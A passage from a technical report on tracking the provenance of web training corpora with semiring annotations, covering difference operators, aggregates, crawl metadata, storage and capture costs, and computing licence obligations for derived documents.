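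The usual repair adds a subtraction called monus, written ⊖. Here a ≤ b means that adding something to a gives b, and a ⊖ b is the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c. For true and false, a ⊖ b means "a and not b", so e ⊖ t is true exactly when e is present and t is not. For counts, a ⊖ b is subtraction that stops at zero.

With counts, monus can misrepresent a blocklist. Three copies of e minus one list entry leaves two copies, but a blocklist would leave none. ProvSQL avoids this by keeping each copy as its own row and subtracting the entry from each. Monus can also fail on the ordered scale of risk, where the result is 0 only if the page's risk is at least as high as the entry's. A high-risk list entry would therefore leave the medium-risk page e in the corpus. A builder can avoid this by giving every list entry the value 1, the lowest risk on that scale.

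Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, asked whether any subtraction could behave well in every semiring. They started from five laws that hold for ordinary tables, with or without duplicate rows:

1. a − a = 0
2. 0 − a = 0
3. a + (b − a) = b + (a − b)
4. a − (b + c) = (a − b) − c
5. a·(b − c) = a·b − a·c

In any semiring where ≤ is a proper ordering, monus is the only operation that obeys the first four laws. The fifth law lets a pipeline subtract either before or after a join. Monus breaks this law in some semirings, including the security levels described earlier, and any other operation would break one of the first four. So no treatment of difference satisfies all five laws in every semiring.

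The other proposals break different laws. One allows negative annotations and breaks the second and third laws. Under this proposal, a blocklist entry for a page that nobody crawled would give the absent page an annotation of −1. Another, from Amsterdamer and colleagues' work on aggregates, keeps a row's whole annotation if the row is missing from the second table and removes the row if it is there. This breaks only the third law, which concerns topping up one source with pages from another. A blocklist works the same way, so this proposal looks like the best choice for this step.

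Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, used computer-checked proofs to correct part of the 2011 result. Amsterdamer and colleagues had listed provenance polynomials and why-provenance among the structures that obey the fifth law, but neither does. The law fails for polynomials, for example, because monus subtracts the coefficients of matching terms. Subtracting first in (a + b)·(a ⊖ b) gives a² + a·b, while multiplying first gives (a² + a·b) ⊖ (a·b + b²), which is only a². Two scripts that subtract at different points can therefore leave different provenance records.

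Polynomials have a worse problem for an auditor because they can lose the record of a removal. Since e and t have no terms in common, e ⊖ t simplifies to e. Setting both letters to 1 afterwards gives 1, as if the blog post were still in the corpus. The remedy is to store e ⊖ t unsimplified and evaluate it only after substituting values, which ProvSQL does by giving subtraction its own node in the stored circuit.

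Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, avoid subtraction by giving each fact a second letter for its absence and setting the product of the two letters to 0. If t̄ means that t is not on the list, the blog post has the annotation e·t̄. This supports questions about missing pages, such as which changes to the list would bring one back. But a page that passed a check against a thousand test items needs a thousand such factors, unless one letter stands for the whole list. Sen and colleagues consider the approach harder to implement than monus.

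Summers and Wu (2026) note in *Data Flow Control* that provenance polynomials still have no universally accepted form for difference, and they exclude queries that use difference from their system for enforcing data policies.

### Totals and thresholds

Some steps depend on a number computed from many pages, such as a token count per site. Suppose the government page c has 800 tokens and g, the second page from its site, has 500. The total is 1,300, and deleting g reduces it to 800. Annotating whole rows works poorly here because the record would need a separate row for every total that some set of deletions could produce. A site with 30 pages could need up to 2³⁰ rows, about a billion.

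Amsterdamer and colleagues annotate the number itself. The total becomes c⊗800 + g⊗500, with one term per page, where ⊗ ties each amount to the annotation of the page it came from. Setting g to 0 leaves c⊗800, and setting c to 1 turns that into 800. The expression is well defined because its values belong to a semimodule, a set whose elements can be added together and multiplied by annotations, much as vectors can be multiplied by numbers. Sums work only with annotations that can be converted to counts. If a + a = a for every annotation a, the method still gives correct minimums and maximums.

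A filter may then compare the total with a threshold, as SQL's HAVING clause does when it filters groups by a total or a count. Amsterdamer and colleagues left such comparisons as symbols, such as [c⊗800 + g⊗500 ≥ 1,000], until the letters have values. Sen and colleagues give them a value in the semiring straight away. For each non-empty subset of the group that meets the condition, their rule multiplies the annotations of the pages in the subset by 1 ⊖ the sum of the other pages' annotations, and adds up the results. Suppose a pipeline keeps a site only if it has at least two pages, and the site has pages c, g and h. With true and false as the values, the result simplifies to "c and g, or c and h, or g and h".

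The new rule matters only for filters that apply a threshold to a number computed from a group, as in the search for repeated passages in *Olmo 3*. A cut-off on a page's own score is an ordinary filter. The rule works best for true-or-false questions. Sen and colleagues proved that it agrees with the equivalent query written without counting if extra derivations add nothing (1 + a = 1) and the fifth law holds. For "at least" conditions, the first requirement is enough, but polynomials and counts don't meet it.

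The rule can require a lot of computation, since a group of n pages has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. For a fixed "at least" threshold in a semiring with 1 + a = 1, only the smallest qualifying subsets matter. With a threshold of two, a site with 1,000 pages still has 499,500 of these subsets. The experiments used groups of at most 13 rows, far fewer than the number of pages on a large website.

Repetition can also depend on group size, which weakens the whole-number rule. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier scheme in which a document with 5 to 100 duplicates appears five times and one with 101 to 1,000 appears eight times. If the crawler had missed one copy of a document with 101 duplicates, the document would appear five times instead of eight, but a stored multiplier of 8 would not change. *FineWeb2* itself sets the weights from the share of documents its filters remove at each cluster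 size, so every weight depends on the whole corpus. A builder can still store the weights as fixed numbers, as long as nobody later treats them as the result of a rerun.

### Classifiers and other data-driven steps

Vinagre and colleagues keep a page only if GlotLID, a language classifier, gives European Portuguese a probability of at least 0.799. A second classifier, EuroFilter, then discards low-quality pages. Multiplying by 1 or 0 records each decision correctly but doesn't record which classifier made it. Representing the classifier by a letter, f, adds this information, and the annotation of the government page changes from c to c·f.

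That product can serve as a list of influences but not as a deletion test. Setting f to zero deletes every page, whereas a pipeline without the classifier would keep more pages than before. The problem gets worse if f is replaced with the product of its training pages. If there are 10,000 labelled pages, setting any one of them to zero also empties the corpus, although a classifier trained on the other 9,999 would presumably make nearly the same decisions. A sensible compromise is to keep f as one letter, store its training data in a separate record, and set f to 1 in deletion tests. If somebody later finds that the classifier was tampered with, they can still use f to find every page it let through.

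It does not identify the pages that the classifier rejected, so those pages and their scores need a separate log. Vinagre and colleagues deduplicate each collection before running EuroFilter, so if the one page kept from a cluster scores too low, the whole cluster is lost, even if another member would have passed.

Missier and Torlone (2024), in *From why-provenance to why+provenance*, look at steps like these in general. Their subject is data-centric AI, where developers improve a model by improving its training data, often with operators that learn from the data as they run. They sort common preparation steps into four classes:

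- **Reduction** removes rows or columns, as a filter does.
- **Augmentation** adds rows or columns, such as a quality score.
- **Transformation** changes values in place.
- **Fusion** joins two datasets or appends one to the other.

Each step of the pipeline is described in PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance. At the coarse level, a step is an activity that used dataset D and generated dataset D′, and D′ was derived from D. At the fine level, the same relations link individual items, so a simple query can follow one item through the whole pipeline. An operator that works in rounds has one activity per round. Earlier work generated such records automatically for pipelines written with the Python libraries Pandas and scikit-learn, and included a prototype that infers item-level links by comparing a dataset before and after a step.

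The design shows which operations ran and which items they changed, but not why an operator picked a particular item. One of Missier and Torlone's examples prunes a training set by converting the items to vectors, clustering the vectors and dropping items that lie close to others. The reason for dropping an item depends on the vector model, the clustering and the neighbouring items. Missier and Torlone conclude that the operator itself has to record why it selected each item, because observing it from outside is not enough. Their position paper doesn't test such an operator. Like lineage, the PROV links they show don't distinguish + from ·, so a corpus builder would have to add the polynomial to the PROV record.

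### The rules side by side

| Operation | Annotation rule | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Pointer from each passage to its place on the page | Exact for copied text, missing for edited characters |
| Filter on a page's own content | Multiply by 1 or 0 | Exact |
| Blocklist or removal of test items | Page ⊖ list entry, stored unevaluated | Missing in plain semirings, exact for true-or-false questions with ⊖ |
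| Language or quality classifier | Multiply by the classifier's letter, f | Approximate: lists influences, fails as a deletion test |
| Exact deduplication | Add | Exact |
| Near-duplicate removal | Add, or "this page and not the ones that displaced it" | Approximate with +, exact with "not" if the matching pairs are on record |
| Total over a group | Sum of annotation ⊗ amount | Exact for counts |
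| Threshold on a group's total or count | Add up the subsets that meet the condition | Exact for true-or-false questions, costly for large groups |
| Pruning by learned similarity | None | Missing |
| Mixing sources | Keep each row's annotation | Exact |
| Repetition | Multiply by a whole number per document | Exact for fixed numbers, approximate if they depend on cluster size |
| Rewriting by a model | Multiply the model's letter by those of its inputs | Approximate: a rerun could produce a different text |
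| Packing | Multiply | Exact for a window's contents, unsuitable for deletion tests |

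## Capturing and storing the record at web scale

Every annotation rule starts from source variables, so a builder has to decide what each variable stands for before collecting any pages. It could stand for an address, a text or a single fetch. In the example corpus, a is the encyclopedia article and b is the mirror's identical copy. A pipeline that identifies its inputs by a hash of the text gives both pages the same variable. The record for x then becomes a + a, and setting a to zero removes x, although the mirror's copy would still be there. Identifying inputs by address causes a different problem, because if a page changes between spring and autumn, one variable stands for two texts.

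Using one source variable per crawl record avoids both problems. The record's identifier serves as the variable, and the address, time and hashes are stored beside it.

### What to write down at the crawl

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Crawl-record identifier | Serves as the source variable and leads back to the stored page |
| Address | Finds all pages from one site, for instance after a complaint |
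| Time of the fetch | Separates versions of a page that changed |
| Hash of the fetched bytes | Reveals any later change to the stored page |
| Extraction tool, version and settings | Explains why one page gave two different texts |
| Hash of the extracted text | Finds exact copies at other addresses |

The header of a WARC record already contains the first four, so a builder who starts from Common Crawl only has to keep them. The last two come from the builder's own pipeline.

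A new extractor can change the hash of a page's extracted text even when the page itself is unchanged, as with RefinedGAW's identifiers. A hash of the fetched bytes lets an auditor see that the page stayed the same and the tool changed. Later steps also need new hashes, because a hash from the extraction stage no longer matches a document that has lost a paragraph. *Olmo 3*, for example, deletes repeated passages after deduplication. Hashes reveal accidental changes, but showing who made the record requires a signature.

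Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, records where and when it collected code separately from the identity of the code itself, and web corpora could do the same. Its *Relational schema* has one table listing the addresses that the archive collects from and another with a row for each visit, giving the address, a visit number and a date. Software Heritage's *persistent identifiers* use a value computed from the object, so the same file has the same identifier wherever it is found. A user can add the place where a particular copy was found to the identifier as context.

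### Why an address is not an origin

The mirror site in the example is the simplest case. Syndication is harder because a news agency's story can appear on hundreds of newspaper sites and may never appear on a public page of the agency's own. The content at an address can also change, because the owner rewrites the page or lets the domain lapse and somebody else buys it.

One option is to treat the oldest copy as the origin, as Software Heritage does for code. Its lookup service looks for the oldest commit (a saved state of a whole project) that contains the object, and returns a place that holds that commit. *Provenance*, the service's documentation, warns that "where does it come from?" generally has no simple and unambiguous answer.

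The rule depends on dates that people can forge. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) studied the archive as it stood in February 2018. About 0.75% of the data was dated 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks, and another 0.1% had dates in the future. The paper attributes most of these dates to conversions between version-control systems and treats forgery as marginal.

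Crawl dates are worse evidence than commit dates of which copy came first. If the crawler reached the mirror in March and the encyclopedia in May, the mirror would count as the origin of x under the oldest-copy rule. It is safer to keep both pages' crawl records and work out a "best" origin only when somebody asks for one. A builder who later learns that the mirror copied the encyclopedia can then correct the answer without changing the records.

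### What open corpora keep

FineWeb, an English web corpus from Hugging Face, has most of the fields in the table. Each row includes the URL, the crawl date, the Common Crawl archive, the record's identifier and the path of the WARC file, so an auditor can find the stored page and read its header. The rows don't include the extractor's version or any information about the copies that deduplication removed. *FineWeb2* adds the size of each document's cluster of near-copies, but not the copies' URLs.

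The Stack v2, a corpus of source code, draws on Software Heritage and uses its identifiers. Each row has separate identifiers for the file's content, the commit and the state of the repository when Software Heritage visited it. The row also includes the repository's name, the file's path and the date of the visit. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, includes a licence in each document's metadata, which few web corpora do.

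The pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*, must keep the crawl date at least until near-duplicate removal, which relies on it. RefinedGAW keeps the fullest history of copies, while German Commons doesn't even include addresses.

Adding the missing fields during the crawl would take little effort, but adding them afterwards may be impossible. A builder can recompute a text hash from the text at any time. Without the identifier or the address, though, the builder would have to find the page again by searching the archive for text that the pipeline may have altered.

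### How much space the record takes

Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. That document count is close to the 9.7 billion web documents in *Olmo 3* after deduplication. Storing one 16-byte identifier per document takes 160 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Sixteen bytes is a sensible length for an identifier. Among ten billion random 8-byte identifiers, about three pairs will match by chance. With 16 bytes, the chance of even one matching pair is less than one in a billion billion. If the identifier is a hash, people who write web pages can also deliberately search for two texts with the same short hash. A full 32-byte cryptographic hash protects against this and takes 320 GB for ten billion identifiers.

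Pointers for every token take far more space. Ten trillion tokens with 8 bytes each need 80 TB, about twice the size of the text itself if a token averages four bytes. Most of those pointers would be redundant, since extraction copies long runs of text and each token's origin within a run follows from the one before it. If each document has 1,000 tokens in ten copied passages, storing a 4-byte starting position and a 4-byte length for each passage takes 80 bytes per document instead of 8,000, and the total falls to 800 GB.

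Deduplication need not add much to the record. Exact deduplication puts each page in one cluster, so the record needs only one row per page, however large the clusters grow. Near-duplicate deduplication also requires the matching pairs, and a cluster of 10,000 pages can have almost 50 million of them. Instead of listing these pairs, a builder can store each page's MinHash band hashes and find the pages that share a band when needed. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses 14 bands, which would take 112 bytes per page at 8 bytes per band.

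These pieces make up a rough budget for a pipeline with the page counts of *Olmo 3*. The figures are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Item | Pages | Bytes per page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule removed the page, if any | 252.6 billion | 1 | 0.25 TB |
| Crawl-record identifier and cluster number | 38.7 billion | 24 | 0.93 TB |
| Band hashes for near-duplicates | 12.8 billion | 112 | 1.43 TB |
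| Passage pointers | 9.7 billion | 80 | 0.78 TB |

The total is about 3.4 TB, less than a tenth of the 40 TB of text in the ten-trillion-token corpus. The first row works only if the log lists pages in the same order as the input, since one byte leaves no room for an identifier. The total excludes the addresses of the 38.7 billion pages, which at 80 characters each would add about 3 TB before compression.

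A synthetic document needs a link to each page the model took as input and one to the model itself, so w links to d, e and m. The model gets a single identifier because listing everything m was trained on would take more space than the rest of the record.

### When one input belongs to thousands of outputs

The budget stays small because a web page has few copies. RefinedGAW had about seven extracted pages per unique text, and *CuraWeb* had between four and five. Source files can recur more often because a commit usually changes only a few files, and an unchanged file belongs to every later commit too.

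Rousseau and colleagues measured how often files recur across commits, using 4 billion files and nearly 1 billion commits. A table with one row for each appearance of a file in a commit would need 8.5 trillion rows, or about 2,100 per file. The number of appearances varied widely. In a sample of about a million files, more than 100,000 appeared in over a hundred commits, and thousands appeared in over 100,000. The smallest files recurred most often, so leaving out files below 100 bytes would make the table much smaller but incomplete.

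They compared three ways of storing the same information, using the 38.2 million commits dated between 1970 and the start of 2005:

| Layout | Rows linking files, directories and commits |
|---|---|
| Flat: every file linked to every commit | 654 billion |
| Compact: older directories stored once and reused | 19 billion |
| Recursive: each item linked only to its parent directory or commit | 2.6 billion |

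The recursive layout is smallest, but a lookup has to go through one directory after another to reach a commit. The compact layout shortens this search. It processes commits in date order, and if a directory contains something new, it links the directory's files directly to the commit. If the directory contains nothing new, the directory itself gets one link to the commit, and the index lists its files only once, however many commits reuse it. A directory of 50 files in 1,000 commits therefore takes 1,050 rows instead of 50,000.

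This is the same saving as leaving a provenance polynomial unexpanded, with the directory acting as a shared bracket. A passage-level record of the web would need it too, because a cookie notice or a licence text can appear on millions of pages. Each such passage should have its own identifier and a single list of the pages that contain it.

Extrapolation from Rousseau and colleagues' test database suggests that the compact index for the whole archive would take about 13 TB. They estimated that the disks would cost about $4,000. The test took four months on a 16-core workstation, and they estimated lookup speed without measuring it.

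Software Heritage now runs a system derived from this design. According to its *swh-provenance design*, building the index takes about a day, and a lookup takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. Lookups are fast because the rows are mostly sorted by the column that users search, and a small index beside each file lists the values in that file, so a lookup can skip almost all other data. Searching by any other column may require reading and discarding gigabytes of data.

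That restriction matters because auditors of a training corpus need to follow links in both directions. They may start at document x to find where it came from or, if they distrust the forum page, start there to find every document made from it. Answering both kinds of query quickly requires two sorted copies of the links, which roughly doubles the storage the links use.

Software Heritage offers the index for download as *Provenance Index (all releases and revisions)* (2024) but lists the size as unknown. Its *Popular 500 python provenance (all releases and revisions)* (2024), a sample from 443 popular repositories, takes 46 GB, or about 100 MB per repository. Popular projects have unusually long histories, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the whole index. For single lookups, Software Heritage has a public interface that takes a file's identifier and returns a place where the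 archive found the file, but only users with permission can use it.

This index covers billions of files, making it the closest working example to a web corpus in size. It shows that an index of this kind can be stored and searched. It provides little evidence about the resources needed for capture, because the links between files and commits already exist in the archive's structure and no step rewrites, merges or cleans the text.

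### What capture costs while the pipeline runs

Recording links during processing slows it down, and researchers have measured the slowdown in several systems. Besides ProvSQL, these include Titian, which records lineage in Spark, a widely used system for spreading one computation over many machines. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes TensProv, which works on tables in Python. The last column of the table compares each test with one Common Crawl archive of 371 tebibytes, or with a corpus of ten billion documents.

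| System | Largest test | Measured cost | Distance from a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvSQL | 10 GB database, one machine with 64 GB of memory | About 2 to 3 times the plain running time overall | About 40,000 times smaller than the archive |
| Titian | 1 TB on 16 machines | Under 1.3 times the plain running time | About 400 times smaller than the archive |
| TensProv | Join of tables with 2.4 and 2.6 million records | 14.58 MB of memory | About 4,000 times fewer records than the corpus |

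ProvSQL's ratio stayed nearly constant on a set of 18 queries as the database grew from 1 to 10 GB, which is a good sign for larger data. Individual queries varied more, and one that computes eight totals over the largest table ran out of memory on databases above 2 GB, so steps that compute totals are the main concern.

Sen and colleagues found storing the circuit harder than computing it. The circuit has one node for each input row and one for each operation, and every query adds more. They first kept it in an ordinary database table, where simultaneous queries interfered with each other. Then they tried shared memory, which was too small and lost its contents in a crash. The current version writes to files that only grow, and a single process controls access to them. A corpus pipeline runs on many machines, so a single process would probably become a bottleneck.

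In Titian's standard form, each machine keeps its own tables of links between input and output records, and a later trace joins the tables backwards from the result. A variant that sent all links to one central server could not finish a word count on more than 2 GB, while the standard form handled 500 GB. It also cut one 200 GB trace from about 15 minutes to 5 seconds by sending each request straight to the machine that held the relevant links.

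The links usually took up to 30% as much space as the input data, and about half as much in the larger word counts. Those proportions come from tasks with short records, and web pages are much longer. An average page in Common Crawl's October archive is about 190 kilobytes of uncompressed content, so a 16-byte identifier adds less than 0.01%.

Titian's tables list contributors without distinguishing + from ·. A corpus builder can fix this by storing the operation type only once per stage. All links in the deduplication stage are alternatives (+), and all links from w to its inputs are joint (·), so the tables and stage descriptions together are enough to rebuild the polynomial.

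TensProv keeps its links in a grid of zeros and ones, with one dimension for the output and one for each input. A 1 means that a specific combination of input records produced a specific output record, and the system stores only the 1s. It finds them with little computation by using the known behavior of each operation. A filter in Python preserves row numbers, so TensProv compares the numbers before and after to find which rows remain. A join does not preserve them, so TensProv adds an identifier column to each input and reads it back from the result. An earlier system by Chapman and colleagues compared the data before and after each step instead. On a census table of 32,561 records, that system needed about 4 GB for its provenance, compared with 10.44 MB for TensProv, although the earlier system recorded every cell separately.

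Extrapolating from TensProv's own figures is risky because storage per record varied widely. The join took less than 6 bytes per record of the larger table, but the five-step census pipeline took about 320. At those rates, ten billion documents would need between 60 GB and 3.2 TB, all of it in memory. The operations that Belhajjame and colleagues cover also don't include merging duplicates. If a builder ran deduplication as a plain removal of rows, the record would link the surviving document to only one of its originals and lose the other.

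Steps run by a language model need a different method, because no database can observe which sentences the model used. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look for a small part of the input from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. When asked to pick out the relevant sentences, three models chose ones that reproduced the answer in only 65%, 74% and 53% of cases on average across five sets of questions. Deleting sentences one at a time is reliable, but on documents averaging 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original query. Their system, BLIP, orders the search better and costs about as much as the original query.

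The result resembles a sentence-level minimal witness. For w, it might show that the model needed one line of the forum page and nothing from the comment. However, the tests used questions with definite answers, and a rewritten web page has no single answer to reproduce. Running the search on every synthetic document would also roughly double the computation needed to write them. It makes more sense to run it only when an auditor asks about a particular document, which requires the builder to have kept the input pages, the instructions and the model.

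### Enforcing a rule without storing the record

A builder who knows in advance how the record will be used may not need to store it. For example, if no document may have a high-risk source, the pipeline can track the highest risk seen so far for each row and drop w at the end because the forum page is high-risk, without storing m·d·e. This works for any positive query because evaluation commutes with such queries.

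Data Flow Control, the framework from Summers and Wu, turns this idea into a general tool. A user writes a policy as a condition on the source rows behind each output row, together with an action such as removing the row. A program called Passant rewrites each query so that the database checks the condition while running it. Most of the saving comes from totals and other aggregates, for which a conventional provenance system keeps a separate row for every combination of inputs, while Passant keeps only the number that the policy needs.

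Passant was tested on five database systems with a standard set of business queries, mostly on a laptop and on databases of 1 and 10 GB. Average overhead was close to zero. On the 10 GB database, it stayed below 10% for every query except one with a nested existence test, which Passant has to turn into a slower join. Recording full provenance by rewriting the query made the two queries with the most derivations 20 to 750 times slower. Summers and Wu put the slowdown from stored provenance in earlier systems at 20% to 10,000-fold. Large numbers of policies need not increase Passant's running time. If a million users each set a threshold on the same quantity, the running time stays flat because only the strictest threshold matters.

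Passant was tested on 10 GB of data on a laptop, which, like ProvSQL's test, is far from the scale of a web crawl. Its scope is also narrower, because it checks one query at a time, while a corpus pipeline is a long chain of separate steps. It handles only queries in which extra input never removes output. These include filters, exact deduplication and mixing, but not blocklists or near-duplicate removal.

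Keeping only the verdicts causes a larger problem later. Suppose the builder enforces the risk rule in 2026 and stores nothing else. In 2028 the operator of the mirror site admits to having altered pages, and an auditor asks which documents depend on them. The stored verdict for x, "passed", was correct under the 2026 ratings but doesn't show whether x depends on the altered pages. If the builder had stored the expression a + b, it could answer with one substitution. Without it, the builder has to rerun the pipeline, which is possible only if the original pages and the old code still exist. Even then, a rerun may not reproduce the text of synthetic documents.

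Some designs fall between keeping a full record and keeping only a verdict. *Ariadne*, a 2019 system for computations on large graphs, answers provenance questions while the computation runs. This took 1.3 times as long as running the computation alone, compared with 8 times for the traditional approach. The developer still has to think of the question before the run ends.

Another compromise is to store quantities instead of links. Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, propose this for systems that process continuous streams, where a million events per second would produce 3.6 billion provenance nodes an hour. In their example, 2,000 records reach one operator from three others, and the system stores three totals instead of 2,000 links. Most mixture tables for training corpora also record totals, in their case the number of tokens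 from each source. Kosyfaki and colleagues acknowledge that totals cannot show which records a filter removed or which ones a merge combined. Their proposal is a research agenda without measurements, and a corpus needs it less than a stream does, because a builder processes a corpus in batches and can describe it with a few links per document.

The record for a corpus the size of *Olmo 3* is only 3.4 TB, so saving space is a weak reason to keep only verdicts. Slower processing is a better reason, but it applies mainly to joins and totals, which are rare in these pipelines. A builder can enforce known rules during processing and still store the links. If the record has to be smaller, the builder should drop what a later run could recompute from the stored pages, such as text hashes and band hashes. The builder has to record the fetch identifiers, the extractor's version and the list of pages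 that each model call read when those steps run.

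## Working out which licences bind a derived document

The licence terms on a derived document depend on which of its sources are alternatives (+) and which must be used together (·). Computing those terms requires a semiring whose values are licences.

The semiring for security clearances, in which + takes the lower level and · the higher, comes close. In the version that Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, define, the levels end with 0, which nobody can access. For licences, the levels become a ranking from least to most restrictive. Four Creative Commons instruments are enough for the example corpus:

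- CC0 gives up the author's rights as far as the law allows.
- CC BY allows any use with credit.
- CC BY-SA also has a share-alike term, so anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same licence.
- CC BY-NC requires credit and forbids commercial use.

The last level, 0, now means that nobody has permission to use the text.

### A false label on the mirror site

Suppose the encyclopedia article a is under CC BY-SA, and the mirror site has put a CC0 notice on its identical copy, b. The polynomial for the merged document x is a + b, so x gets the less restrictive of the two licences, CC0. The share-alike term is lost, although the encyclopedia's contributors never waived it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this licence laundering, the stripping or replacement of rights and obligations as a dataset or model passes from one publisher to the next.

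Taking the minimum gives the wrong licence here because the mirror had no rights to give away. It would be correct if both labels were genuine, since an author who publishes the same text under two licences lets readers choose, and most will choose the less restrictive one. The deeper record a + a·s, which includes the mirror's copying, would have prevented the mistake. The copy then has the more restrictive of CC BY-SA and CC0, so x is CC BY-SA. But crawlers don't record who copied whom, so a builder usually has only a + b.

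A cautious builder can take the maximum for alternatives as well as for joint use, which gives x the most restrictive licence anywhere in its lineage, CC BY-SA. As with lineage, absent documents then need a special mark, because the lowest licence would otherwise serve as both 0 and 1. Brandizzi and colleagues did much the same with their mixed datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of training datasets, also took this approach. Where a dataset had several licences, it recorded the strictest terms on permitted use, attribution and share-alike.

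The cautious rule can exclude a licence that a user could validly choose. If a government agency offers page c under an open licence on its own site and under restrictive terms through a data vendor, the rule applies the vendor's terms. Falsely restrictive labels, such as an "all rights reserved" footer on a public-domain text, also cause errors. If each of a text's seven copies independently has a one-in-ten chance of carrying such a footer, the maximum is wrong 52% of the time. The minimum would be wrong equally often if the same proportion of labels were falsely permissive.

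It is better to keep the minimum but set a copy to 0, meaning no known permission, until somebody has traced its label to the rights holder. Then x gets CC BY-SA, the less restrictive of CC BY-SA and 0. A text with no confirmed label gets 0. Tracing labels takes work, but the builder can start with the most permissive label on each text and stop at the first one that proves genuine.

### Terms that conflict

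A ranking has a second weakness, which even the cautious rule doesn't fix. Suppose the blog post e is under CC BY-NC, and the model m rewrites x and e together as a new document v, whose polynomial is (a + b)·m·e. The article's share-alike term requires publishing v under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, but the blog post's licence forbids commercial use. No licence for v satisfies both. If CC BY-NC ranks as more restrictive than CC BY-SA, the maximum is CC BY-NC, and publishing v under it would break the article's licence.

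*Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well licences fit on a single scale of permissiveness. The researchers asked language models to compare all 4,278 pairs of the 93 licences that users can select on Hugging Face. They defined one licence as more permissive than another if any work that complies with the second also complies with the first, but not the reverse. The models' answers put 2,459 pairs in order and left 838 incomparable. The researchers then predicted a permissiveness score for each licence from 13 features, such as whether it requires attribution. Ranking the licences by this score reversed 20.7% of the ordered pairs.

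These judgements come from language models, and a lawyer might order some pairs differently. More importantly for a corpus, even a perfect ordering would not show which licences are compatible. Oderinwale and colleagues observe that a downstream licence can be stricter than an upstream share-alike licence and still violate it, as happens with v.

The algebra also needs a way to record that two terms conflict, which incomparable levels alone don't provide. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) describes an earlier proposal with such levels, the access lattice, in which neither of two clearances has to be higher than the other. Any two levels in a lattice have a lowest level above both. For CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC, the natural candidate is CC BY-NC-SA, which has both the ShareAlike and NonCommercial terms. But CC BY-SA doesn't let anyone publish an adaptation under CC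 BY-NC-SA.

### Sets of obligations

Sets can do this. Amsterdamer and colleagues used them to repair subtraction in the security semiring, replacing each row's level with the set of credentials that allow a user to see it. A result's set is the union of two rows' sets if either row is enough to derive it, and the intersection if both are needed. This report adapts the method to licences below, adding one more layer because a document can have several possible sets of obligations.

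Call each set of obligations a bundle. A document's value is the set of bundles under which somebody may use it, and meeting every obligation in any one bundle is enough. The two operations are:

- A + B = A ∪ B. Alternatives pool their bundles.
- A·B = {S ∪ T : S in A, T in B, with no conflict in S ∪ T}. Joint use merges each bundle of one source with each bundle of the other, and drops any merged bundle that contains two conflicting obligations.

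The value 0 is a set with no bundles, so no use is permitted. The value 1 contains only the empty bundle, so any use is permitted without obligations.

These operations obey the semiring laws. Apart from dropping bundles with conflicting obligations, they are the rules of why-provenance with obligations in place of sources. Dropping those bundles preserves the laws because adding obligations never removes a conflict, so a conflicting bundle can be dropped at any step without changing the result. A builder can therefore compute the bundles from a stored polynomial at any time.

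In the example, the values are:

| Source | Licence | Bundles |
|---|---|---|
| a, encyclopedia article | CC BY-SA | {credit a, release under CC BY-SA} |
| b, mirror's copy | CC0, falsely | the empty bundle |
| e, blog post | CC BY-NC | {credit e, no commercial use} |
| m, model | no terms, for now | the empty bundle |

A requirement to release a derived document under CC BY-SA conflicts with a ban on commercial use, because CC BY-SA permits commercial use. The provenance model has to record which licence each share-alike obligation requires, because the share-alike term in CC BY-NC-SA is compatible with such a ban.

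If the builder accepts the mirror's label, x has two bundles, the article's and the empty one. Multiplying by e turns the first into a conflict, which is discarded, and the second into {credit e, no commercial use}. So v appears to be available for non-commercial use, but only because of the false label. If the builder sets b to 0, x has only the article's bundle, and v has no bundle.

| Method | Terms on x | Terms on v |
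|---|---|---|
| Ranking, minimum for alternatives | CC0 | CC BY-NC |
| Ranking, maximum throughout | CC BY-SA | CC BY-NC |
| Bundles, mirror's label accepted | CC BY-SA or CC0 | credit e, no commercial use |
| Bundles, mirror's label set to 0 | CC BY-SA | no permitted release |

Only the last row is right for both documents. The bundles detect the conflict, but they can't detect a false label.

The model may add its own obligations. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the terms for some models, including GPT and Llama, restrict the use of their output to develop competing models. For such a model, m has the bundle {no competing models}, which v and w inherit. The letter m can also handle licences that forbid adaptations, such as CC BY-ND. If m's bundle also includes the mark "adapts", and that mark conflicts with "no adaptations", any rewrite of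 a CC BY-ND page gets 0, while an exact copy is unaffected.

Not every product in a polynomial represents an adaptation. Creative Commons licences distinguish adapting a work from including it unchanged in a collection, and share-alike applies only to adaptations. A corpus can therefore contain x and e side by side without a licence conflict. A training window that contains both has the annotation (a + b)·e, and computing licences from that annotation would wrongly produce a conflict. The builder should compute licences from the annotations before packing, as with deletion tests.

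Dropping conflicts makes the product of x and e equal 0, even though neither value is 0. Such values are divisors of zero, and none of the standard semirings that Grädel and Tannen list has any. They prove that if a semiring has divisors of zero, replacing every non-zero value with "true" no longer gives correct answers about whether something holds. A document with the value 0 may therefore still be in the corpus. The builder has to evaluate the polynomial twice, once with true and false to see whether v is in the corpus, and once with bundles to see on what terms.

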